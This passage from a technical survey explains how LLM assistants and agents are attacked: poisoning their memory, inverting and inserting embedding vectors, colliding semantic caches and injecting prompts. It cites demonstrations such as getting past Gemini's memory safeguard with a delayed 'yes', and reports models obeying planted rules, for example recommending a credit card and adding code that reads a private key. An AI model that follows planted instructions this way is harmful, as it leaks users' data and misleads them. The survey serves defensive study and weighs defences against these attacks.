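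The stores started with at most four records, far fewer than a busy hospital's would hold. The attacker asked 10 to 15 questions per target, among 30 to 50 ordinary ones. When the researchers raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on patient numbers fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% for medicines and shopping.

#### When users don't share memory

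MINJA assumes that all users' records go into one memory. Dong and colleagues consider this common and cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example. That example doesn't fit, because the setting controls whether OpenAI may use a person's content for training and does not load one person's saved memories into another's conversation.

If each user has a separate memory, the attacker's records stay in the attacker's own account. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack the victim's account, but someone who did that could already read its conversations and give the agent orders, so MINJA would add little except persistence. A shared memory is still a realistic design for an agent that learns from a whole company's work, and the attacker wouldn't need to hijack an account in that case.

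### Demonstrations on ChatGPT and Gemini

Keeping each user's memory separate doesn't protect a user whose own assistant reads the attacker's text. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page or document could make ChatGPT save false memories about the user who had asked it to read the text. OpenAI at first treated his report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability.

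In September 2024 he published a more serious version for ChatGPT's Mac app, which he called SpAIware. The planted memory was an instruction to send the conversation to his server through an image address in every answer, the same kind of channel that EchoLeak later used. ChatGPT also loaded the memory into new chats, so the leak continued after the original conversation ended. OpenAI updated the app to block this way of sending data out, but the update did not stop outside content from creating memories.

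In February 2025 Rehberger got past Gemini's safeguards by delaying the write to memory. He prepared a document with an instruction to save false facts if the user later replied with a common word such as "yes". The user asked Gemini to summarize the document and then replied with such a word, which Gemini treated as permission to save. Google judged the attack's likelihood and impact to be low. Gemini notifies the user when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could find the false entry and delete it.

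These are product demonstrations without success rates. Gadgil and colleagues describe another, by Cisco, in which a malicious software package's own code directly edited the memory files of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The changes persisted across projects and restarts until Anthropic patched the flaw.

### Recommendations planted by companies

In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported what may be the first widespread use of memory poisoning by ordinary businesses. Websites had added buttons for summarising a page with an AI assistant. Each button opened the assistant with a pre-filled prompt that also asked it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies and called the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

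These are real-world attacks, but Microsoft's count of prompts doesn't show how many assistants saved the instruction or gave different advice because of it.

Laboratory tests of whether such an entry would work have had mixed results. Gadgil and colleagues planted a rule in a workspace file that told the agent to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about finances. In ten trials each, GPT-5.5 always recommended the card, GPT-5.2 did so four times, Claude Haiku 4.5 once and Claude Opus 4.7 never. Xie and colleagues tried to change agents' preferences through stored text and succeeded only 6.8% of the time, because the agents usually kept to the criteria they already had. Planting a false fact worked 73.6% of the time. A company might therefore gain more from planting a claim about its product than from planting a request to be recommended.

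There is also some evidence of more hostile use. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on malicious skills in the ClawHub registry that wrote to agents' memory files to make their instructions persist.

### How often stored instructions take effect

Xie and colleagues measured each stage of the attack in a laboratory demonstration with 486 cases and five models. In the first session, the agent received the attacker's request and, on average, saved the attacker's content in 77.4% of cases. The researchers then ended the session, deleted the conversation and gave the agent an ordinary task in a later session. Of the saved entries, 86.3% reached the model in that session, and 64.6% of those had the intended effect. The full attack succeeded in 41.9% of cases.

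Models failed at different stages. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 saved only 37.0% of the attacks but acted on every one that was later retrieved. Llama 3.1 8B saved 96.3% and acted on 39.6%. A defence that helps one of these models might help the other very little.

How often an assistant saves planted text depends heavily on how it writes to memory. In informal attempts, Gadgil and colleagues could not easily get Claude Code and Codex to overwrite their own memory files after reading outside content. They planted the text themselves for their main tests, so those tests show only how the products respond to text already in memory. *MemoryDojo* instead covers systems that process every session automatically. Its attacker added one instruction to one tool result, and four of the five systems stored at least part of it in about 98% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which extracts facts from each session,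 did so in 61%.

What happened afterwards varied much more. The table gives the share of later tasks in which an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna carried out the attacker's aim:

| Memory system | Main form of storage | Simple instruction | Optimised instruction | Mixed tasks after a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | Graph of relations | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
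| Letta | Layers, one always loaded | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | Facts linked to past sessions | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

A second model optimised an instruction by rewriting it repeatedly after seeing how earlier versions had performed. Graphiti's low rates come largely from how it retrieves stored text. In one banking test it stored the whole instruction, but its search returned only short factual statements that omitted it.

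For the last column, the researchers mixed tasks from four subject areas and first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations. Every system did better than on the same mixed tasks without this history, because the planted entry had more competition. An assistant that someone has used for a year may thus be harder to poison than a new one. However, even a low success rate per task adds up over a run, and with Memora the attack still worked at least once in 45% of the runs.

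### Defences for memory

Prompt filters work poorly against planted memory entries. Four guardrail models that Xie and colleagues tested on their attacks flagged at most 14.8% when the text first arrived and at most 36.2% when it was retrieved from memory. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag MINJA's questions. It caught 123 of 135 about patient numbers, but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

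Other defences control what the application stores and loads. The arguments for them are based mostly on how the attacks work, because most of the tests needed to compare these defences have not been done. *MemoryDojo* leaves a systematic evaluation to future work.

Separating memory by user is the clearest improvement because ordinary code can enforce it and it confines MINJA to the attacker's own account. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lists shared memory pools as a way for one user's information to reach another. The shop has no reason to let one customer's notes influence another's session. Separation does not stop Rehberger's attacks, in which the victim's own assistant wrote the entry.

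If an application records provenance, it stores each note with its source, such as the user's own words, a web page or an email. It could then refuse to load notes from outside sources as instructions, and an investigator could trace a harmful action back to the session that caused it. The system has to keep the source label when it merges or rewrites notes. It also has to label copies, because an agent that acts on a planted note may save a record of doing so, which looks like the agent's own experience. With optimised instructions in *MemoryDojo*, such copies were present in 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved any planted content. An agent's finished work can also influence what it does later. Claude Haiku 4.5 put code that reads a private key into a first program in 60% of Gadgil and colleagues' trials, and into a second program in all of them. The researchers think that seeing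 the code in the first file made it less suspicious.

Users would notice a crude planted entry if they had to confirm each memory before it was saved. The request has to come from the application's interface and show the exact text, because Gemini accepted an unrelated "yes" in the chat as consent. Confirmation works better for assistants that save a few notes a month than for those that process every session, because users who are asked that often would soon approve everything. Users could still approve a plausible entry, such as the changed reimbursement recipient.

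Making memories expire limits how long a planted note can do harm, but it also removes useful preferences, which the user must then repeat. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant records just before the victim's request, so a time limit wouldn't prevent such an attack. Expiry would help most with notes that load in every session. In *MemoryDojo*'s mixed tasks, the attack's effect faded for four of the systems, but with Letta it was still at about 15% after more than 30 sessions.

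Users or administrators can delete entries that slipped through, but only if someone reviews the memory. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the planted credit-card rule, ignored it, and asked the user whether to remove it. In tests that ran over several sessions with no user to answer, the rule was still in the file at the end nine times out of ten, where a less careful model could still read it.

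## Attacks on the embedding vectors themselves

Planted documents and notes are text, which the application turns into embeddings in the normal way. An attacker can also work with the numbers directly. People use the phrase "embedding-level attack" for at least four different things, and each needs different access:

| Attack | What the attacker gains | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering text from stored vectors | The documents or messages behind the vectors | A copy of the vectors and, for most methods, the ability to query the embedding model |
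| Inserting or altering vectors | Influence over what a search or a cache returns | Write access to the vector database, or a way to submit text that the application will embed |
| Changing a model's input embeddings | Influence over what the model writes | Control of the program that runs the model, or of its weights |
| Extracting a model's embedding layer | Part of the vendor's model | An ordinary customer account, if the vendor's interface reports enough detail |

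In their position paper on threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues use the phrase in yet another sense, to mean requests reworded to get past a filter, such as one that presents a break-in as a scene from a novel. The attacker needs access only to the chat box.

### Recovering text from a vector

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied an attacker who has a stolen vector $e$ and can query the embedding model $\phi$ that produced it. The attacker wants the text whose own embedding is closest to the stolen one:

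$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x}\cos(\phi(x),e)$$

There are far too many possible texts to try them all. The researchers' method, Vec2Text, therefore trains two language models, one to guess and one to correct:

1. The guessing model reads the stolen vector and writes a text.
2. The attacker embeds this text with the victim's embedding model.
3. The attacker subtracts the new vector from the stolen one to see how far off the guess is, and in which direction.
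4. The correcting model reads both vectors, the difference and the guess, and writes a better text.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the vectors match or stop getting closer.

In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about a German glass artist. The first guess had his name and country right but the wrong birth date and town, and its cosine similarity to the target was 0.85. The fourth guess matched the hidden text exactly, including the commas.

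Most of the method's power comes from embedding each guess. In a test without that feedback, the attack recovered only 4.2% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% with it. The best results came from keeping several candidate texts in each round:

| Embedding model | Average length | Recovered exactly | Word overlap (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, an open model | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 99 |
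| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 32 tokens | 60.9% | 96 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 81 tokens | 8.0% | 84 |

Thirty-two tokens is only about 24 English words. An embedding has the same number of entries however long the text is, which may be why longer texts are harder to recover. Morris and colleagues did not test texts longer than 128 tokens, and many applications embed longer passages.

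An attacker may need much less than exact recovery, though. The researchers also attacked embeddings of hospital notes that were cut to 32 tokens and had invented names in place of the patients' real ones. They recovered only 26.0% of the notes exactly but got the full name right in 89.2% of cases.

### Newer embedding models

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted Vec2Text to two more recent commercial models. They attacked 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table shows how many they recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

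| Type of text | GTR-base | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related requests | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General requests | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased general requests | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

These rates are lower than the earlier ones, but they don't show that embeddings have become safer. The best rate for GTR-base, which is in both studies, fell from 92.0% to 14.8% although the model didn't change. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction, kept one candidate per round, and used texts from different sources than the training data. An attacker who ran more rounds and kept more candidates would probably achieve higher rates.

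The 47.4% figure also needs careful interpretation because the health-related texts were requests to a chatbot, not patient records, and many may follow stock phrases, such as questions about a disease's symptoms. A language model could guess some of these without much help from the vector, and the study doesn't include a run without the vector to show how many. It also reports only one training run per attack. For OpenAI's model, that run took about 62 hours on five professional graphics cards, which a small company could afford.

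### When the attacker doesn't know the embedding model

Vec2Text needs access to the victim's embedding model. An attacker can often get this, because many companies use the same few models. The vectors are much harder to use if the attacker doesn't know which model produced them, since two models give the same text completely different numbers.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found a way to translate between models anyway. Their method, vec2vec, takes a collection of vectors from the unknown model and another collection from a model the attacker can use. The two collections come from different texts, so no pair of vectors shows what a correct translation looks like. The training program instead looks for translations with these properties:

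- As a group, the translated vectors look like real vectors from the attacker's model. A second network tries to tell them apart, and the translator learns to defeat it.
- A vector translated into the other space and back returns to where it started. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two translations, $\|F_2(F_1(x))-x\|^2$ should be small.
- Vectors that were close together before translation are still close afterwards.

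When the researchers dropped either the there-and-back rule or the closeness rule, the translations were no better than random. The method works because different embedding models seem to arrange texts in a similar way, even though their vectors differ.

Using a million vectors from each model, the researchers translated vectors of Wikipedia text from one model to another and checked whether the correct counterpart was the closest of 8,192 candidates. For models with different architectures, the correct counterpart was the closest in 82% to 100% of cases. The same translators succeeded in only 1% to 60% of cases on medical records.

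The method's accuracy depends heavily on the number of vectors. For one pair of models, a translator trained on 50,000 vectors from the unknown model found the right counterpart 81% of the time, but one trained on 10,000 did so only 1% of the time. A shop with a few thousand documents would therefore be a poor target.

The researchers also translated the vectors of 50 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron and tried to turn them back into text. For the best pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the result revealed something about the original in up to 80% of cases. This is a loose standard. One reconstruction correctly mentioned an expense report that was on its way but had no usable details. The researchers had also trained the translators on a million vectors that the "unknown" model produced from Wikipedia text. An attacker who stole only a mail archive's vectors would have to train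 on those instead.

Other methods reduce what the attacker needs. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes ZSinvert, which doesn't require training a new model for each embedding model. It recovers the main meaning of a text but still has to query the victim's embedding model. *ALGEN* (2025) presents an attack that needs only a few leaked samples, and reports that earlier attacks trained on 100,000 to 5 million. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) uses leaked pairs of texts and vectors to build a substitute for the victim's model, so the attacker never has to query the original. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) finds that all the reconstruction attacks it compares need either the embedding model or some leaked text-vector pairs.

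### What a stolen vector database gives away

An assistant needs the text of each passage it retrieves, so many applications store the text next to its vector. If the shop's application does this, someone who copies its vector database can read the passages directly and doesn't need to reconstruct them through inversion.

Inversion matters when someone has the vectors but not the text. Morris and colleagues consider a company that sends only its vectors to an outside search service, believing that the service can't read the documents. Their results suggest that the service could reconstruct many of the short ones. In the shop, customers' questions and the notes in the assistant's long-term memory would be most at risk, while long policy documents would be harder to recover word for word. Morris and colleagues conclude that a company should protect embeddings as carefully as the text they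 came from.

A thief may find vectors that the company thinks it has deleted. Many vector databases arrange their entries in a graph and follow its links to find close matches. Removing an entry would break links, so the software usually just marks the entry as deleted and leaves it out of search results. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested this in the laboratory by deleting 500 of 5,000 entries:

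| Software | What happened to the deleted vectors |
|---|---|
| ChromaDB | The researchers read all 500 from the index file |
| FAISS | This type of index has no delete function, so the researchers could read all 500 |
| Weaviate | The files grew after the deletion, but the researchers could not read their format |

The result for Weaviate is only a hint, since a database can grow for other reasons. The researchers then ran Vec2Text on deleted vectors of 98 short biographies and recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places. They recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, which they attribute to the difference between those notes and Vec2Text's training text.

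This attack requires the raw files, which an attacker could get from a dishonest administrator or a badly configured backup. Chakraborttii and colleagues point to earlier breaches in which whole database directories became public. An old backup would still contain the vectors after the company cleaned up its live database.

#### Customers who share one store

A company that serves many businesses may keep all their vectors in one database, label each entry with its owner, and filter every search by that label. If a programmer forgets the filter in one place, or an import attaches the wrong label, one business's question can retrieve another's documents without anyone inverting a vector or tricking the model. The model then quotes those documents in its answer.

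OWASP warns of such leaks in its list but doesn't say how many have occurred. A separate index for each customer is safer than a filter on a shared index, because a query that omits the filter condition can't then reach every customer's data. Separate indexes cost more to run when there are thousands of small customers.

### Adding noise to the vectors

A company can try to make stolen vectors useless by adding a small random number to every entry. The search still has to work, so there is a limit to how much noise it can add. Morris and colleagues measured both effects on GTR-base. They scored retrieval by NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages come near the top of the first ten results, and reconstruction by BLEU, which compares short runs of words with the original on a scale from 0 to 100:

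| Noise level | Retrieval quality (NDCG@10) | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Adding noise at a level of 0.01 ruined the reconstruction and reduced retrieval quality by only about 2%. Morris and colleagues pointed out that the attack in this test did not account for noise, so noise may protect less well against one that does.

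Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, built one that does. They first explain why noise does so much damage to Vec2Text. If the attacker can query only a noisy version of the embedding model, both the stolen vector and the vector of each guess contain noise. Subtracting one from the other doubles the variance. For a vector with $d=768$ entries and a noise level of $\sigma=0.01$, the leftover noise has a length of about

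$$\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\sqrt{d}=\sqrt{2}\times 0.01\times\sqrt{768}\approx 0.39$$

As the guesses improve, the real difference shrinks but this remainder does not, so the correcting model ends up chasing noise. The researchers therefore put a network in front that removes some of the noise from both vectors. It learns to do this from noisy vectors alone. On short texts embedded with GTR-base, the results were:

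| Attack | Noise level | BLEU | Word overlap (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | 0 | 62.5 | 86.6 |
| Vec2Text, trained on clean vectors | 0.01 | 13.5 | 50.1 |
| Vec2Text, trained on noisy vectors | 0.01 | 19.2 | 58.1 |
| With noise removal | 0.01 | 48.8 | 77.2 |
| With noise removal | 0.02 | 39.7 | 72.0 |

Doubling the noise therefore didn't help much. A company could add more, but its own search stops working at a noise level somewhere below 0.1. Defenders may be worse off in practice than in this test. If a company adds noise to vectors from a public embedding model, an attacker can still get clean vectors from the same model, which would make it easier to train the noise remover.

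#### Scaling and transforming

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes another proposal, which multiplies all the vectors by a secret number. This is weak protection, because dividing a vector by its length removes the secret number.

*Transform Before You Query* (2025) reports better results from converting vectors with a learned transformation. Vec2Text's BLEU score fell from 52.5 to between 0.8 and 2.6, while Recall@300, the share of the right passages that are among the 300 closest, fell by about 1%. Recall could fall further in an application that gives its model only five passages, because it depends on a much shorter list. The test also used an unmodified version of Vec2Text. Noise looked just as effective in 2023, and both vec2vec and ALGEN work by learning how one embedding space maps onto another, so an attacker might be able to learn this transformation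 too.

### Encryption and access control

Encrypting the stored files protects the vectors if someone steals a disk or backup, but not if an attacker takes over the running database or logs in with an account that can read it. Encryption doesn't reduce retrieval quality, because the application decrypts the vectors before searching them.

Encryption also protects deleted vectors, provided the key is completely erased. Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted vectors and then destroyed the key, after which Vec2Text recovered no personal details. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors. The researchers warn that a normal delete command in SQLite, a widely used small database, can leave the key readable on the disk.

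Access control helps protect the running system. The shop's assistant needs to search the database and receive passages, but it doesn't need to receive the vectors or export the whole collection. If its account lacks those rights, an attacker who takes over the assistant gets much less.

### Inserting and altering vectors

With planted passages and AgentPoison's records, the application computed the vector itself, so the vector matched the text.

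An attacker who can write directly to the database can take the vector of a common question about returns and attach a passage on any subject to it, so the passage no longer has to resemble the question to be retrieved. The owner can detect this by embedding the stored text again and comparing the result with the stored vector. This check would not catch a planted passage whose vector was computed from its own text.

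An inserted vector can also attract many different questions. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) calls its version a black-hole attack and bases it on the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. A simple calculation shows why the middle of a collection is a dangerous place. Suppose a question $q$ and an unrelated passage $p$ are independent random points with the same average position $c$ and the same spread $V$. Then the average squared distances are

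$$\mathbb{E}\|q-p\|^2=2V\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\|q-c\|^2=V$$

A vector placed at $c$ is thus typically closer to the question than an unrelated passage is. A passage that answers the question can be closer still, so such a vector would do the most damage when the collection doesn't answer the question well.

The same paper describes attacks on the embedding model. An attacker who tampers with the model during training can use a rare word in a text to force the text's vector to a chosen position. Embedding the stored text again with the same model would not reveal the tampering.

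### Collisions in semantic caches

Running a large model costs money, so some applications save its answers in a semantic cache, which stores each answer with the embedding of its question. When a new question arrives, the application looks for a saved question whose embedding is close enough. If it finds one, it returns the saved answer without running the model.

Suppose the shop's cache reuses a stored answer when the similarity between two questions is above 0.95. A customer's question about her cracked lamp has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and an attacker has already asked a question with the embedding (0.6, 0.8). The similarity is 0.96, so the customer gets the answer to the attacker's question.

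*LaCache* (2026) sets out two conditions for a deliberate attack. Let $x$ be the victim's question, $f$ the model and $h$ the key under which the cache files a question. The attacker needs a question $x^*$ such that

$$f(x^*)=y^*\qquad\text{and}\qquad h(x^*)=h(x)$$

where $y^*$ is the harmful answer. In other words, the model has to give the harmful answer to the attacker, and the cache has to mistake the victim's question for the attacker's. The attacker also has to ask first, or the cache may already hold a proper answer.

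*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026), which presents an attack called CacheAttack, argues that this weakness is inherent in semantic caching. Unlike the hashes that pin tool descriptions, a cache's key has to stay almost the same when a customer rewords a question, which makes it possible for an attacker to find a different question with a matching key. Raising the threshold makes this harder but also reduces the money the cache saves.

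In LaCache's own tests, its defence stopped every attack and took about as long per question as an unprotected cache. That result covers one variant of the attack, which relies on prompt injection.

A shared cache can also leak data without an attacker. If one customer asks where her parcel is and the application saves the answer, the next customer who asks the same thing may receive the first customer's address. The shop can mostly avoid this by caching only answers that contain no personal data. A separate cache for each customer would also confine an attacker's entries to the attacker's own account, although the application could reuse far fewer answers.

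### Changing a model's input embeddings

A language model has its own embeddings, stored in its weights as a table with a list of numbers for each token. The model looks up these lists before it processes a text. An attacker who can change them can push the model towards an answer that its safety training would normally prevent. The changed lists don't have to correspond to any real token, so a filter that checks the prompt's text may not detect the attack.

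A customer who types into a chat box can't do this, because the application accepts only text. The shop would be exposed if it ran an open model on its own server and an attacker broke in, if it downloaded a model whose embedding table someone had altered, or if its server accepted ready-made embeddings from outside instead of text. An attacker who broke into the server could also simply rewrite the model's answers. The defences are therefore ordinary server security and checking where the model came from.

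### Extracting a model's embedding layer

At the other end of a language model, a last layer turns its internal state into a score for every possible token. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that a customer could work out this layer from the answers of a commercial model. If $h$ is the internal state, a list of $d$ numbers, and $W$ is the layer, then the scores are

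$$z=Wh$$

A model may have tens of thousands of possible tokens but an internal state of only a few thousand numbers. If $d$ is the count of those numbers and $W$ is the matrix that converts them into a score for each token, every list of scores is a combination of the same $d$ columns of $W$. An attacker who collects more than $d$ lists can find $d$ by counting how many are linearly independent, and can then reconstruct $W$ except for an unknown change of coordinates.

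The researchers extracted the whole layer from OpenAI's ada and babbage for less than $20 and found that the models' internal states had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. They also found the size of gpt-3.5-turbo's internal states and estimated that extracting its layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack was demonstrated on commercial models that are now old. It took the vendor's property, one layer out of many, and gave no access to customers' documents or to the tools behind an application.

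## Limiting what a misled model can do

Attacks can reach the model through poisoned tuning data, tool descriptions, planted documents or saved notes, but the most serious harm usually occurs when the application carries out something the model wrote. Audits of tuning data and scans of tool descriptions each protect one route. Defences that work across routes aim either to make the model resist bad instructions or to design the application so that a misled model can do little.

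### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers train models to give some sources precedence over others, an arrangement they call an instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the ranking that OpenAI uses. The model vendor's system message comes first, then the application developer's message, then the user's, and tool results come last. Let $B_0$ contain every possible response, and let $C_i$ contain the responses that satisfy the instructions from source $i$. Going down the ranking, the model should narrow its choice by the rule

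$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if at least one response is in both}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the shop forbids revealing other customers' orders and a review asks for them, the model can't satisfy both, so it should ignore the review. But the rule applies only when instructions conflict. Suppose a review asks the model to send a copy of every reply to a second address, and no higher-priority instruction mentions copies. Read literally, the rule allows this. To prevent it, the shop would have to forbid such copies in advance or tell the model not to follow any instructions in tool results.

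Guo and colleagues taught the ranking through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. Each task has a simple rule from a high-ranking source, such as never revealing a PIN, and a gap for a lower-ranking message. A second model fills the gap with an attack, tries it on the model in training, and revises it within a fixed number of tries. A short program then checks whether the response followed the rule. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, so the model can't score well by refusing everything.

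After this training, GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranking instruction 94.1% of the time on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, the rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the trained model still failed 11.8% of the time. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model in ordinary conversations fell from 71% to 66%.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that current methods rely on a few role labels fixed during training. The shop's order database, the courier's server and a stranger's review all reach the model as tool results, so they share the lowest rank even though the shop trusts them very differently. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that trained models can still give too much weight to a lower-ranking request. Good test scores may not carry over to a working agent. *IH-Benchmark*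 (2026) notes that an earlier test, IHEval, supplies the tool calls and results in advance instead of letting the model run the tools.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and suggests that a large collection of attacks may hide many repeats of the same one.

### Injection detectors

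A detector is a separate program, usually a small model, that reads incoming text and estimates whether it contains an injection. The application can then block flagged text before the main model reads it. Some detectors check the agent's steps instead.

VentureBeat reports that Meta's PromptGuard 2, which classifies text, and AlignmentCheck, which audits the agent's behaviour, together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo. In this public benchmark, agents work through 97 tasks while some of their tools return planted instructions.

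Detectors mostly recognise typical-looking injections. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) ran two versions of Meta's classifier on 8,400 business emails. Half contained a sentence claiming authority for the assistant to act, and the other half had a neutral sentence in its place. The classifiers scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The test was harsh because Meta trained the classifiers to find overt injections and the emails contained none. But attackers can write emails like these too, and Aim's EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier in much the same way.

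False alarms also limit how useful a detector can be. If the shop's assistant reads 10,000 messages a day and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, about 100 honest customers a day will have trouble getting an answer.

Defences tested only on fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (USENIX Security, August 2026) covers this problem.

### Current test results

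Some developers now report how often an attacker succeeds within several attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. The Japanese site TechFeed describes the benchmark used to produce them, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

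Gray Swan also publishes its own results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in late 2026 and covers models from many developers. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report some of the tracker's injection results.

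| Model | Attack succeeded within 15 attempts | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Opus 5 system card |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Opus 5 system card |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Opus 5 system card |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Opus 5 system card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Opus 5 system card |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
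| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Frontier Hazard Tracker |

The two sets of attacks may differ, so only figures from the same source can safely be compared. Even so, the gap between the best and worst models is very large. A shop that runs an open model such as Nemotron on its own server should assume that a persistent attacker will mislead the model.

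The number of attempts matters because an attacker can post many reviews. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Against Opus 5, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded, so this formula predicts about 3% for 15 attempts, somewhat more than the reported 2.0%. The difference is much larger for the older Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that single attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Apparently, attacks never succeed in some scenarios but eventually succeed in others. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

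Anthropic also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is impressive, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%.

Tests also quickly become too easy. The benchmark in the Opus 5 card replaced one on which Claude models had almost reached the top score. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the common robustness tests, and describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find new weaknesses. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's own figure of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol's robustness to indirect injection, compared with 99.99% for direct injection. These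 figures don't measure success within 15 attempts, so they can't go in the table.

PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, uses long office tasks in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark and claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It also claims that no other known benchmark has a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5% figure.

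### The argument that agents may always fall for injections

Abdelnabi, who also worked on the 2023 paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, and Bagdasarian think that better training and detection can't close the remaining gap. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email may contain no suspicious instruction, and separating instructions from data doesn't show whether the approval is real, which is what matters here.

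Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the head of department approved the refund. In the other, an attacker made up the approval, and nothing the agent can check contradicts it. Since the agent sees the same thing both times, it must pay with the same probability $p$:

$$P(\text{blocks the honest request})=1-p,\qquad P(\text{carries out the attack})=p$$

The two always add up to 1, however the agent is trained. An agent that pays less often stops more attacks but turns away equally many honest requests.

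The argument holds only if some claims remain unverifiable and the attacker can imitate an honest case without contradicting anything the agent has verified. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that such pairs of honest and malicious cases always exist, so the "may" in their title is important. The existence of such pairs depends on what the agent can check in a particular application, and they expect these pairs to become more common as agents become more autonomous.

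In a laboratory demonstration, a model wrote emails to get an assistant to send a message its user had not authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent one in response to 0.67% of the original emails. After the attacking model rewrote its emails in up to 15 rounds, with three separate tries per case, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 cases. The most common trick was a quoted thread containing a fake earlier message from the user. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, including 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4. These results provide little evidence about data theft, because any reply counted as a success.

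Even if the argument is right, a designer can choose which mistake to make. The shop could set $p$ to zero for refunds to a new account and pass every such request to an employee, who can phone the customer. Honest customers would wait longer, but nobody could get a refund just by making up an approval. For a harmless action, such as resending a returns form, the shop could set $p$ close to 1.

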